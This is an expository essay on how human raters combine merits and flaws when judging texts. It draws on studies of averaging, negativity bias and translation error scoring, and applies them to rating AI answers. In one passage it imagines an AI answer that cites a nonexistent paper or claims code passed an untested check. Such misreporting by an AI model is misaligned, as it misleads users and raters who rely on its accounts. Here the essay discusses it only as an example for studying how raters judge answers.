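Weaver and colleagues tested whether extra information of any kind lowers a judgment by adding a second five-star amenity to a hotel. People offered $119 for a hotel with two such amenities and $110 for a hotel with one. This fits the idea that people average the amenities with an initial impression, but only about twenty people took part and the difference could easily be due to chance.

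These studies deserve less confidence than they appear to in the table. The iPod comparison had 42 evaluators, whose offers varied by around $100, and a drop of $65 for a free song is implausibly large. The differences between evaluators in the first three studies have p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. The seventh study, about a film director's portfolio, reports a mean of 7.06 on what it describes as a seven-point scale, which is impossible. The marketing firm ConversionXL tested the idea on six products and found weak support overall. The exception was a camera, which people valued about $50 more when it came with a spare battery.

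Presenters also compared the two packages side by side, while each evaluator saw just one. Krüger (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, found in three experiments that people liked a bundle more when they could compare it directly with the same item without its extra. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, similarly found in four studies that people averaged when they judged a package alone and added when they judged two together. Some of the presenters' enthusiasm for extras may therefore come from the comparison rather than the role. This matters a great deal for AI answers because most preference data are comparisons, which a later section discusses.

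### When people add

People don't always add when they compare options side by side. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, Rosnow (1970) had men and women judge which of two sets of incomes was higher in economic status. In each pair, one set had the higher sum and the other had the higher mean. To illustrate, three incomes of $8,000 have a higher sum than two of $10,000 ($24,000 against $20,000) but a lower mean ($8,000 against $10,000).

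People tended to favor the set of incomes with the higher sum when the incomes all belonged to one person or to different members of a family, but the set with the higher mean when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group. Both preferences grew with the size of the difference.

This experiment is probably the most instructive because only the description changed, while the numbers and format stayed the same. Families pool what they earn, so a small second income makes a household richer. A low earner who joins a group doesn't make anybody richer, but does suggest that the group is less well off than it seemed. It therefore makes sense to add incomes for a family and average them for a group. If people can switch rules this easily, human judgment probably doesn't have one underlying rule for combining information.

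How people read an offer can also affect how they judge it. In Weaver and colleagues' fifth study, 45 evaluators saw the $1,750 scholarship with or without the extra $15 for textbooks. Those told to form a general impression were less happy with the extra money than without it (4.85 against 6.00). Those told to memorize the components were about equally happy either way (6.69 against 6.44). They may have added the two amounts, since $15 is less than 1% of $1,750, or they may have ignored the $15, and the study can't distinguish the two. The instructions also affected presenters. When memorizing, 21 of 27 included the textbook money, compared with 13 of 30 when forming an impression.

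A sixth study found a similar split by temperament. Evaluators who scored low on *prevention focus*, a concern with avoiding losses, rated the scholarship 5.86 without the textbook money and 3.67 with it. High scorers rated it 4.63 without the money and 4.80 with it. Weaver and colleagues take this to mean that cautious people consider the components one by one. If so, a rater who checks an answer line by line for mistakes may behave more like an adder than one who reads it through and reports an impression.

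The camera battery suggests that extras are also more likely to add to a judgment when people can use them than when they are just packaged with something better, although one marketing test is weak evidence for this. A spare battery lets the owner use the camera for longer, while one free song adds very little to an iPod.

### Is a text a total or a sample?

*Averaging as a General Principle of Information Integration* (Singh, 1979) concludes from experiments on attraction, leadership, job satisfaction and several other subjects that weighted averaging may be a general principle of human judgment. The paper opens with the example of grading a term paper, but the experiments it reviews are mostly about people, groups and jobs. Rosnow's work on incomes suggests that this choice of subjects could matter, because people judge a person or group from its parts, and a quality like likableness is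 not the sum of the adjectives that describe someone.

For judgments of that kind, averaging is close to what a statistician would recommend. Suppose that an author has some underlying quality, that each paragraph is a noisy measurement of it, and that the best guess before reading is $s_0$. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the best estimate after reading follows the averaging formula, with each weight equal to the precision of the measurement (one over its variance). This accounts for the set-size effect, since four good paragraphs are stronger evidence of a good author than one. A mediocre paragraph should lower the estimate when the others were excellent. Levin's shoppers were also estimating from a sample, because they saw only a few of a store's prices.

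For a reader who wants the contents of the text, adding makes more sense than averaging. Four correct steps toward fixing a computer are worth more than two, and a mildly useful fifth step still adds value, as a second income does for a family. The fifth step also takes time to read, which an adder can count as a small negative value.

Readers can average or add the parts of most answers, and which they do probably depends on their purpose. Someone who asks for café names can take the good ones and ignore the rest, so weak suggestions do little harm. Someone who asks about a drug interaction and can't check the answer has to judge how far to trust it, so a vague paragraph is a reason to doubt the precise ones next to it. Segments, such as list items or steps, are easier to add up than attributes, because a reader can count useful steps but can hardly total clarity and tone.

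Paid raters typically didn't ask the question and won't use the answer, so extra useful content is worth little to them personally. An instruction to pick "the better response" leaves unclear whether they should add up what a user would gain or judge how good the writing is. They may lean toward judging the writing, especially when they can't verify the facts, but none of these experiments had people rate AI answers.

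Rosnow's design would be easy to adapt. Raters could choose between response A, which has two excellent paragraphs, and response B, which has the same paragraphs plus a mildly useful aside. One group would be told that a user needs as much usable material as possible, and the other that the text is a sample of an assistant's work. If the first group preferred B and the second preferred A, the first would have added the values of the parts and the second would have averaged them. If both groups preferred A, either averaging or a dislike of padding could explain it, so the aside would also have to be tested in a weak answer.

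## When does one flaw outweigh the rest?

If people average with fixed weights, a serious error lowers their judgment by as much as an equally extreme merit would raise it. In many experiments, though, the bad part counts for more. Psychologists call this *negativity bias*, a name that covers several different effects. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), distinguish four:

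- Negative potency: a bad event has more impact than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases.
- Steeper negative gradients: as an event approaches in space or time, dread grows faster than anticipation.
- Negativity dominance: people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the values of its parts would predict.
- Negative differentiation: people have more varied words and concepts for bad things than for good ones.

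Only negativity dominance describes how a rater combines the parts of a response. Potency affects the earlier step, when the rater gives each part a value. Rozin and Royzman illustrate the difference with a person for whom losing $100 is exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. If that person is unhappy after both events, the unhappiness comes from how the two events combine.

Measuring dominance against the sum of the parts makes it easy to confuse with averaging. Response C from the earlier example has parts worth 8, 8, 8 and −6, with a sum of 18 and a mean of 4.5. A rating of 4.5 is far below the sum, but a rater who gives it has put no extra weight on the −6 error. A test with one good and one bad part of equal strength is safer because the sum and the mean are both zero.

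Rozin and Royzman also cite a study by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis (2000), which found no negativity bias when it compared descriptions containing only bad attributes with descriptions containing only good ones. That suggests bad parts get extra weight mainly when they are mixed with good ones, as they are in most AI answers.

### Pairs of acts and pairs of traits

In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), students rated how wrong it would be to do both of two bad things, such as pocketing a tip meant for a waitress and poisoning a neighbor's barking dog. One hundred students rated 25 pairs, and another 38 rated 64 pairs. Other students had already rated the acts one at a time, on a scale where 9 was the harmless end. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth scored 8.79, and poisoning the dog scored 1.95.

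Replacing a bad act with a trivial one improved the rating much less when the other act was serious, a pattern that appeared in the ratings of 85 of the 100 students. Under averaging with constant weights, the improvement should be the same whatever the other act is. Averaging still predicted the mean ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.94, but adding a term for the gap between the two acts explained more than half of the remaining variance.

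The pattern remained when Birnbaum removed every pair containing either of the two worst acts. It also appeared in the second experiment, where new labels left more room for serious wrongs, so it probably did not arise just because the students had run out of room at the "seriously wrong" end of the scale.

Both acts in each of these pairs were bad, and the worse one carried extra weight, so a flaw can outweigh the rest even when the rest is also poor.

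The diverging lines for pairs of personality traits, described earlier, show a pattern similar to that for immoral acts: improving one trait helped less when the other was bad. Birnbaum found that this interaction came mostly from pairs that included an unlikable trait. The ratings showed no interaction among the likable traits alone, although the experiment on differences between people suggested that the rating scale was hiding some. If raters treat AI answers the same way, correcting one of two serious errors will do little to improve their judgment of an answer until the other is corrected too.

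### Two ways to give a flaw extra weight

Averaging can accommodate these results if a part's weight depends on its value, which is called *differential weighting*. When Birnbaum fitted such a model to the trait ratings, the least likable traits had a value of 1.49 and a weight of 1.92, while the most likable had a value of 7.83 and a weight of 0.90. With these weights, a person with one trait of each kind averages 3.5, compared with 4.7 under equal weights. The fit was close, but the model needed ten parameters for fifteen data points.

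Under *configural weighting*, a part's weight depends on its rank within the set. For two parts the rule is

$$J = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \omega\right) v_{\text{best}} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \omega\right) v_{\text{worst}}$$

When $\omega$ is 0, this is a plain average. At −0.5 it is the worst-flaw rule, and at −0.3 the worse part has 80% of the weight. The same rule can be written as the mean plus $\omega$ times the gap between best and worst, which is the form used earlier for longer sets. With $\omega$ at −0.3 and no initial impression, the four responses come out as follows:

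| Response | Values of the parts | Mean | Gap | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 8, 8, 3 | 6.33 | 5 | 4.8 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, −6 | 4.5 | 14 | 0.3 |

The order A, B, D, C lies between the order for averaging (A, B, C, D) and the order for the worst-flaw rule (A, D, B, C).

A small change in $\omega$ makes a large difference to whether good material can make up for the error in C. If C had $k$ excellent paragraphs and the same error, its judgment would be

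$$J = 8 - \frac{14}{k+1} + 14\,\omega$$

With plain averaging, C needs three excellent paragraphs to beat D, which has two passable paragraphs and no errors. C needs eleven if $\omega$ is −0.2. If $\omega$ is −0.3, no number is enough, because the judgment of C never rises above 3.8. A rater can therefore be averaging, in a sense, even when no amount of excellent writing would make up for one serious error.

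The formula fails for long answers. If an answer has five equally weighted parts, each has 20% of the weight. Taking 30 percentage points from the best part leaves it with −10%, so improving that part would lower the overall judgment. A version for long answers would have to move less weight or take it from several good parts.

Differential and configural weighting make different predictions about how much a minor flaw matters when a major one appears. Under configural weighting with $\omega$ at −0.3, improving the aside in B, worth 3, by one point raises the judgment by 0.63 because it is the worst part. If one of the excellent paragraphs became a serious error, the same improvement would raise the judgment by only 0.33. Under differential weighting, the aside's own weight would be the same in both answers. In Birnbaum's larger experiment on immoral acts, the gap between the acts still mattered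 after the model allowed weight to rise or fall steadily with value, which favors configural weighting. The trait experiments couldn't distinguish between the two.

### Why a bad part might deserve more weight

One explanation is that bad traits leave less doubt about a person. People called intelligent may or may not be likable, but people called cruel rarely are. If each trait suggests a range of possible impressions, it makes sense to rely more on the trait with the narrower range.

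Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992), in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, tested this by asking 135 students to imagine 100 people described by a trait, or by a pair of traits, and to say how many they would dislike very much, dislike, feel neutral about, like or like very much. In their model, the weight of a trait is one divided by the standard deviation of its range:

$$J = \frac{v_1/\sigma_1 + v_2/\sigma_2}{1/\sigma_1 + 1/\sigma_2}$$

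The estimated standard deviation was 0.71 for the least likable traits and 1.09 for the most likable. That gives the bad trait about 1.5 times the weight of the good one, or 61% of the total if we ignore the initial impression. In the configural formula this is an $\omega$ of about −0.1, a fairly mild bias. But when students combined a very likable trait with a neutral or moderately likable one, the result was closer to the *better* trait, so the lower of two parts evidently doesn't always get extra weight.

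The same reasoning applies to AI answers. A clear layout is weak evidence that an answer is good, but an invented source is much stronger evidence that it is bad.

Skowronski and Carlston proposed a related explanation in 1989, based on how *diagnostic* a behavior is. A behavior is diagnostic of a category if most members of the category show it and few other people do. A lie is much stronger evidence about a person's honesty than a true statement, because honest people seldom lie but dishonest people tell the truth much of the time. For ability, a brilliant act is stronger evidence than a stupid one, because clever people sometimes do stupid things but people who lack ability rarely do something brilliant.

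According to Rozin and Royzman, Skowronski and Carlston found in 1992 that dishonest behavior outweighed honest behavior, but that highly intelligent behavior outweighed stupid behavior. Someone who acted very intelligently once and stupidly three times still came across as intelligent.

A hypothetical example shows how large these asymmetries could be. Suppose an honest author invents 2% of statements and a dishonest one invents 30%. An invented statement is then 15 times as likely to come from the dishonest author, while a true statement is only 1.4 times as likely to come from the honest one (98% against 70%). It therefore takes about eight true statements to offset one invented statement.

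Suppose a capable author solves a hard problem 60% of the time and an incapable one 2% of the time. The capable author is 30 times as likely to succeed, but the incapable one is only 2.45 times as likely to fail (98% against 40%). One success is therefore stronger evidence that the author is capable than three failures are that the author is incapable.

### A dishonest answer and a clumsy one

None of these experiments used AI answers, so applying their results to a dishonest answer and a clumsy one is an inference. Suppose one answer cites a paper that doesn't exist, or says that code passed a test nobody ran. If raters see this as dishonest, it should lower their rating far more than a correct citation raises it, and further correct citations should do little to bring the rating back up. It should also lead raters to give less credit to statements they can't check, which would make the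 flaw appear to have even more weight.

Suppose an answer repeats itself and takes a detour but solves a problem that most people can't. If raters weight each feature by its diagnosticity, or how well it distinguishes capable authors from incapable ones, the solution should dominate the verdict and the clumsiness should matter little. A feature's diagnosticity depends on the difficulty of the task. If capable authors slip on simple arithmetic once in a thousand times and incapable authors once in ten, incapable authors are 100 times as likely to slip. A blunder on an easy question should therefore lower the rating sharply, even when nobody suspects dishonesty.

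A rater choosing between a dishonest answer and an incompetent one would probably reject the dishonest one. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* (2022) cites evidence that moral traits shape overall impressions of people more than competence does.

However, raters can take the same false sentence for a lie or a mistake. An experimenter could show two groups the same answer with a faulty citation, telling one group that the year is mistyped and the other that the paper doesn't exist. A much larger penalty in the second group would support the prediction that raters penalize apparent lies more than mistakes. But a citation to an invented paper is also less useful than one with the wrong year, so the experimenter would need a condition in which both citations were equally useless to the reader.

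Diagnosticity concerns what an act reveals about its author, so it should matter less to raters who only want a working recipe and can tell that it works.

Mild faults may also reveal very little. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017) argues that people more readily expect a moral person to do something moderately immoral than an immoral person to do something moderately moral. A slight exaggeration would then be weak evidence of dishonesty. Rozin and Royzman likewise cite studies in which negativity bias was much clearer for extreme traits.

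### Rules that allow no compensation

In all the weighting models so far, a strong part of a response helps at least a little, but under strict non-compensatory rules it makes no difference once another part has decided the judgment.

One example is the conjunctive rule, which sets a cutoff for each part. If every cutoff is 0, response C fails and the other three pass. The rule doesn't rank A, B and D, so the rater needs a second rule to rank them. A rater who screens first and then adds up the parts would rank the responses B, A, D, C, which is very strict about serious errors but still rewards padding.

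A person who chooses *lexicographically* compares the options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. If correctness comes first, an answer that scores 9 for correctness beats one that scores 8, however badly it is written. Real raters would probably treat small differences as ties, which can produce a cycle. Suppose a rater ignores any difference in correctness smaller than 2 and then decides by clarity:

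| Answer | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 8 |

Suppose a rater prefers answer Y to answer X because Y is clearer, and answer Z to Y because Z is clearer still, but prefers X to Z because X is more correct. If each answer gets a single score, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a third rule, *elimination by aspects*, in 1972. An aspect is a desirable feature that an option either has or lacks, such as being free of factual errors. The person picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to come up, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This continues until one option remains. Aspects that all the options share eliminate nothing, so with two options only the differences matter:

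$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{U(A \setminus B)}{U(A \setminus B) + U(B \setminus A)}$$

Here $U(A \setminus B)$ is the total importance of the aspects that A has and B lacks. Suppose only A is free of errors (importance 6), and only B is clear (3) and well formatted (1). The rater then picks A 60% of the time. If B gains another aspect that A lacks (2), the rater picks A 50% of the time.

A single aspect decides each of these choices, and no other aspect compensates for it. Over many choices, however, the probability of preferring a response depends on the summed importance of aspects, so extra merits seem to compensate for the error. An analyst who has only the overall percentages could easily mistake this rater for one who adds up merits inconsistently. Asking raters for the reason behind each choice might help, if they can report it accurately.

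People seem to use strict rules mainly to save effort. In a 1976 study of apartment choices, *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making*, the psychologist John Payne found that people tended to compare two apartments fully, but when they had more to choose from, they first eliminated some based on a few attributes. A rater comparing two short answers has little need for such shortcuts, but is more likely to use them when ranking eight answers or when given only a minute to compare two very long ones.

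People may also refuse a trade on principle. Rozin and Royzman asked 14 students to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. None would press it, and 13 said they would refuse no matter how many people felt the pleasure. The exercise was informal, and many people object to hurting one person for another's pleasure, whatever the amounts. But a rater might react similarly to an answer that helps someone commit a crime, and give it no credit for its clear layout.

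Whether the good and bad parts can be separated probably matters as well. Rozin and Royzman quote a suggestion by Kanouse and Hanson (1972) that people overweight bad components only when they can't separate them from the good ones, as when a rancid taste ruins a soup. A reader can skip one bad restaurant in a list of ten, but can't as easily skip a false step in the middle of a proof, because the later steps depend on it. The false step also makes the other parts less valuable, so even a rater who simply adds up the value of the parts would have reason to mark the proof down heavily.

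### Is a flaw heavy because it is bad or because it is rare?

Some psychologists doubt that people have a general tendency to overweight bad things. *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias* (Unkelbach, Koch and Alves, 2021) attributes asymmetries between good and bad to the information people encounter, because negative information is rarer and more varied than positive information. *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity* (Alves, 2016) explains that negative information is more varied because most attributes have one good range with a bad range on either side. For example, an answer can be too short or too long, and its tone can be curt or gushing.

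A flaw could carry extra weight because it is rare and unlike the other sentences, even if readers have no special sensitivity to bad things. Suppose a reader groups similar sentences and then averages the groups. If an answer has nine good sentences worth 8 each and one error worth −6, the mean of its sentences is 6.6, but the average of the two groups is only 1. Grouping would also help a poor answer. With nine such errors and one good sentence, it would raise the score from −4.6 to 1. If readers judge this way, a rare merit should stand out in a bad answer as much as a rare flaw does in a good one.

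Some evidence for this comes from *evaluative conditioning*, in which people come to like or dislike something because it appears with pleasant or unpleasant things. Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalyzed earlier data and found no negativity bias. They point out that these experiments usually show equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant things, whereas unpleasant ones are rarer in life. They then varied the proportions in preregistered studies with 785 people. The psychology magazine In-Mind summarizes this line of research as showing that rare things have more impact, whether they are good or bad.

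That can't fully explain Birnbaum's results, though. Those experiments used every level of likableness equally often, and the bad traits still had more weight. The students may have brought expectations from everyday life, where they had met more honest people than malicious ones. Liking a picture because of what appears next to it is also a simpler task than judging a person from two conflicting traits.

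Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, looked for the asymmetries in a more realistic setting. In the first of three experiments, 72 students learned about eight imaginary neighbors, one everyday behavior at a time, and updated a rating of each neighbor's warmth on a 100-point scale. After ten behaviors, mainly warm neighbors had gained 19.0 points and mainly cold ones had lost 22.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 96 students, competent neighbors gained 18.3 points and incompetent ones lost 19.8. According to the diagnosticity account, competent behavior should have moved the ratings more than incompetent behavior.

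The students also predicted the neighbors' future behavior. They thought warm neighbors were 34.9 points more likely to act warmly than coldly, but cold neighbors were only 10.5 points more likely to act coldly than warmly. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the warm behavior had more influence, but I think the students simply expected warm behavior from everyone. On average, they thought it 12.2 points more likely than cold behavior, and a warm history and a cold history each moved the predictions 22.7 points from that average.

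These experiments are good evidence against a large bias when the behavior is mild and everyday. They are weaker evidence about serious faults, because the cold behaviors included lying about a late bus but nothing as serious as poisoning a dog. The method may also have reduced the bias, since the slider started at each student's previous rating, which encouraged small adjustments.

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018) argues that "bad is stronger than good" is too poorly defined to confirm or refute. Differences in expectations, in how momentous the events were and in the demands of the task could explain many of the results. This is a serious problem for comparisons such as a bad marriage with a good one, because nobody knows when the two are equally extreme. It is less serious for Birnbaum's experiments, which compared the effect of the *same* change in one trait when the other trait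 was good and when it was bad.

On the other side, Baumeister and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, feedback and many other subjects, and found hardly any exceptions to the pattern that bad things affect people more than good ones. They report that this difference remains when studies control for diagnosticity and salience. "Hardly any" seems too strong, given the results for intelligence and Rozin and Royzman's view that memory is mostly biased toward good events.

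A flaw can also gain influence by prompting people to look for others. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021) describes two experiments in which expert reviewers scored research proposals and then saw other experts' scores. Reviewers who saw lower scores lowered their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. Their comments showed that seeing lower scores had prompted them to look for further weaknesses. A rater who finds one error in an AI answer may also start looking for more, and then judge the answer on several flaws that a more trusting reader would have missed.

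If rarity matters, raters who mostly see excellent answers should give each error more weight, and raters who mostly see bad ones should be impressed by a single good paragraph. An experimenter could test this by placing response C among twenty excellent answers for one group of raters and among twenty poor ones for another. C would look better among the poor answers by contrast alone, so each group should also rate a version of C without the error. If the error lowers C's rating by about the same amount in both groups, its rarity in the current batch doesn't explain its weight.

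## Do quality scores follow the number of errors, their density or the worst one?

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge other people, brands or bargains. A machine translation is more like an AI answer, and evaluators often mark every error in it. Some also score the whole text, so researchers can compare the errors they seem to have noticed with the score they gave.

A rater might count the errors, compare their number with the length of the text, or look only at the worst one. Suppose a faultless translation scores 100 and a major error costs 20 points:

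| Translation | By number | By errors per 20 words | By the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, one major error | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 words, one major error | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 words, two major errors | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 40 words, two major errors | 60 | 80 | 80 |

Scoring by density is a form of averaging, because one bad sentence in ten lowers a mean half as much as one in five. Scoring by number is a form of adding, except that correct text adds nothing. A rater who gave every good sentence a positive value would score long translations higher. Translations can show how flaws combine but not whether raters add up merits in this way, because the original fixes the content and a translator who adds something useful has made an error.

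### A fixed penalty per error

Many expert evaluations of translation use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Annotators mark each error, classify it and call it minor or major. They give no overall score, so, as *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) explains, a formula has to compute one from the marks. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, give the usual version:

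$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

This formula penalizes long texts. If a translator makes one major error every 100 words, a 50-word passage will score −2.5 on average and a 500-word passage −25, though the quality is the same. A careless 20-word sentence with one major error scores −5, which is better than the −10 given to a careful 400-word text with two.

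Programs that imitate human scores can have the same problem. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six automatic metrics on professional translations they assumed were error-free. They started with one short passage and added the next four from the same document. All six metrics scored the longer text lower in every language, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. They traced MetricX-24's drop to its training data, which contained so few long translations without errors that the metric had learned to treat length as a sign of errors.

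*LQM* (2026) warns that dividing the penalty by the length can distort the scores of very short and very long segments. One wrong word in a three-word sentence would count as much as ten wrong words in a thirty-word sentence.

### Marks and scores from the same person

To find out which formula describes human raters, researchers need marks and overall scores from the same people. Error Span Annotation, or ESA, provides both. Annotators highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then set a slider between 0 and 100 for the whole segment, which can be a sentence or a paragraph. Kocmi and colleagues used the method on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. The scores correlated with the marks as follows:

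| Errors marked | Correlation of score with count | Correlation with count divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Major | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| Omissions | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Minor | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The plain error counts predict the scores better in every row, which is evidence that raters add errors up rather than average them. Segments with longer original text also scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.16). If errors occur at a steady rate, adding them up would produce this pattern, but judging by density would not.

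The comparison is somewhat biased against averaging, though, because dividing by length produces extreme values for very short segments, such as a two-word heading with one error, and a few extreme values can greatly weaken a correlation. A better test would use only segments with exactly one major error and check whether longer ones score higher, as they should if raters average errors over length but not if they add them up.

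Kocmi and colleagues also tried different penalties for major errors. The formula agreed best with the annotators' own scores when the penalty for a major error was 4.8 times that for a minor one, very close to the 5 in MQM. But the correlation between the number of major errors and the scores was −0.52, which means that the number of major errors explains only about 27% of the variation in scores.

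Some of the rest is probably quality that the marks don't capture. The annotators' slider scores agreed better with independent expert MQM scores than the scores the formula gave from the same annotators' marks (rank correlations of 0.227 against 0.170 in one group and 0.250 against 0.236 in another). Marks can also count one problem twice. One annotator marked a wrong German verb in two places, because its auxiliary was wrong too, and gave the translation a score of 70.

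Two levels of severity are also very coarse. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues asked 25 students to rate Chinese descriptions of photographs on a scale from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, made by changing a single character. When the students could see the photograph, descriptions with the wrong age or type of clothing scored about 53, those with the wrong color about 33, and those with the wrong gender 25. An earlier study had found color errors to be the most serious and age errors the least, so the ranking isn't stable either. Because each description had only one error, the experiment measures how serious each type of error is but doesn't measure how raters combine errors.

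### What the tutorial taught

The ESA weights are weak evidence about human judgment, because annotators first had to complete a tutorial that told them where to put the slider. A translation with one minor error should get 80, one with a major error 20, and one with a missing word 5. The tutorial therefore took off 20 points for a minor error and 80 for a major one, a ratio of 1 to 4. The annotators' ratio was 1 to 4.8, so they may simply have been following the tutorial.

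The tutorial may also have affected the comparison between number and density. Most of its examples were translations of one very short sentence about a dog running outside. Annotators learned how much an error should lower the score of a four-word sentence, but no example showed them that the same error should lower the score less in a sentence of forty words.

However, the labels on the slider may lead annotators to base the score on the worst error. The instructions in *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for running such evaluations, use 66% for text with minor issues in grammar or consistency and 33% for text with major gaps. Because these labels describe the kind of problem but not the number, an annotator who follows them literally has no reason to score a text with three minor issues lower than a text with one.

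The annotators didn't all follow the tutorial anyway. Two groups scored the same translations, and their average scores can be compared with what the tutorial's penalties would give if annotators simply added them up:

| Group | Errors marked per segment | Score if penalties add up | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual annotators | 0.45 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Professional translators | 1.00 | 60.8 | 84.5 |

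The first group's average is almost exactly what adding up the penalties predicts. The translators marked more than twice as many errors but gave higher scores. Either they took off much less for each error, in which case no single set of penalties describes both groups, or most of the errors they marked were in a few terrible segments whose scores couldn't drop any further.

### Missed or forgiven?

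A flaw may barely lower a score because the rater noticed it and forgave it, or because the rater never saw it, like the one who missed the wrong date in the earlier example. Only the first case reflects the rater's combination rule.

To check whether raters were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", and compared the scores of the original and damaged versions. The average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, and the original scored higher in 86% of cases.

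A drop of 27 points is small for a run of nonsense, given that the tutorial took off 80 for a major error. We can't tell from the averages whether annotators were lenient or some of them missed the nonsense. The average drop would be about the same if everyone took off 27 points, or if one annotator in three missed the nonsense and the others took off 40 points each.

The marks help only a little, because annotators marked the nonsense in just 56% of cases. In at least 30% of cases, then, the score was lower even though nobody had marked the planted words. Some annotators must have noticed a problem without marking it, though ordinary inconsistency would also produce some of these lower scores. So a missing mark doesn't prove that a rater missed the error.

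Annotators are generally inconsistent in marking errors. When annotators with MQM experience repeated the task two months later, they marked overlapping text in only 29% of cases. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators who reviewed existing marks agreed better with other annotators afterwards. But they also accepted some of the false errors that the researchers had planted among the marks, and one reviewer kept nearly 79% of the planted errors.

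Time and expertise make a large difference to what people notice. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, took English-to-Russian translations that a public evaluation campaign had already scored and gave them to two new groups. One consisted of in-house evaluators who used ESA. The other consisted of 13 professional linguists, who rated errors on a five-point scale of severity and scored accuracy and fluency separately. Both groups saw eight translations of each segment together, which could itself affect the scores. Averaging over the eight translations gives:

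| Evaluators | Median time per segment | Errors marked | Average score | Points lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaign | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 86.7 | 20 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 70.9 | 9 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 78.3 | 5 |

The linguists marked seven times as many errors as the campaign's annotators, but their scores were only about 8 points lower. The extra errors weren't all trivial, since the share of major errors was 34% in the campaign and 37% among the linguists. (The linguists' score is the average of accuracy and fluency, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.)

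Raters who find more errors seem to take fewer points off for each. One explanation is that raters adjust to the range of quality they see. A linguist who finds four or five errors in a typical segment may treat that as normal and use the slider to separate better translations from worse ones. If so, a penalty per error estimated from hasty raters will be far too large for careful ones. Hasty raters may instead have lowered their scores for problems they sensed but didn't take the time to highlight.

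An older experiment shows how much raters of AI answers can miss. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write four kinds of answer to 40 general questions: correct, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, and with about three major ones. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words, and the researchers corrected the answers by hand where necessary. The major errors could be glaring, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

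The raters chose between two answers or declared a tie, and Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. Among 377 crowd workers, short correct answers were rated 970 and short answers with major errors 937, which corresponds to preferring the correct answer about 55% of the time. Among 20 experts, who all held at least a master's degree, the ratings were 1029 and 832, which corresponds to preferring the correct answer about 76% of the time.

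The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study apparently didn't notice the errors, or didn't check for them. They also judged accuracy separately, and on accuracy alone the short correct answers had a rating of 963 and the short answers with major errors 955. If the workers had noticed the errors but found the answers helpful anyway, they should still have rated these answers as much less accurate. Raters today compare much better answers, whose errors are harder to find, so the problem may well be worse now, at least for raters who work without tools.

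A researcher can tell whether raters missed an error or forgave it by asking them about it after they give their verdict, or by pointing it out to half of them beforehand. If the score drops only among the raters who were told about the error, the others had missed it. If the raters who were told still give a high score, they forgave it.

### The number of errors or the worst one?

A score that falls as errors accumulate looks like evidence for adding, but a worst-flaw rater would produce the same trend. The more errors a text has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is serious. Suppose that a third of all errors are major, and that a rater looks only at the worst error, giving 80 if it is minor and 20 if it is major. The average scores would be:

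| Errors in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from a worst-flaw rater | 100 | 60 | 47 | 38 | 32 |

This rater never counts errors, but the only sign of this is that each further error lowers the score by less. A rater who adds up errors could show the same pattern as their scores approach the bottom of the scale.

The ESA data can do little to show whether annotators summed the errors or scored by the worst one, because the two rules differ only for segments with at least two errors, and most segments had fewer. At an average of 0.45 errors per segment, if errors fell at random, about 64% of segments would have none, 29% would have one, and only 7 or 8% would have two or more. Even the ratio of 1 to 4.8 could come from annotators who looked only at the worst error.

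In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) studied texts with more errors. Audio descriptions tell blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen. Two professional describers, one for German and one for Italian, rated descriptions by two AI systems and by humans without knowing which was which. They tagged errors from a list of 24 types and gave each description one to five stars. Ratings fell steadily as the number of errors rose, with an R² of 0.964 for Italian and 0.923 for German, which would mean a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in ratings.

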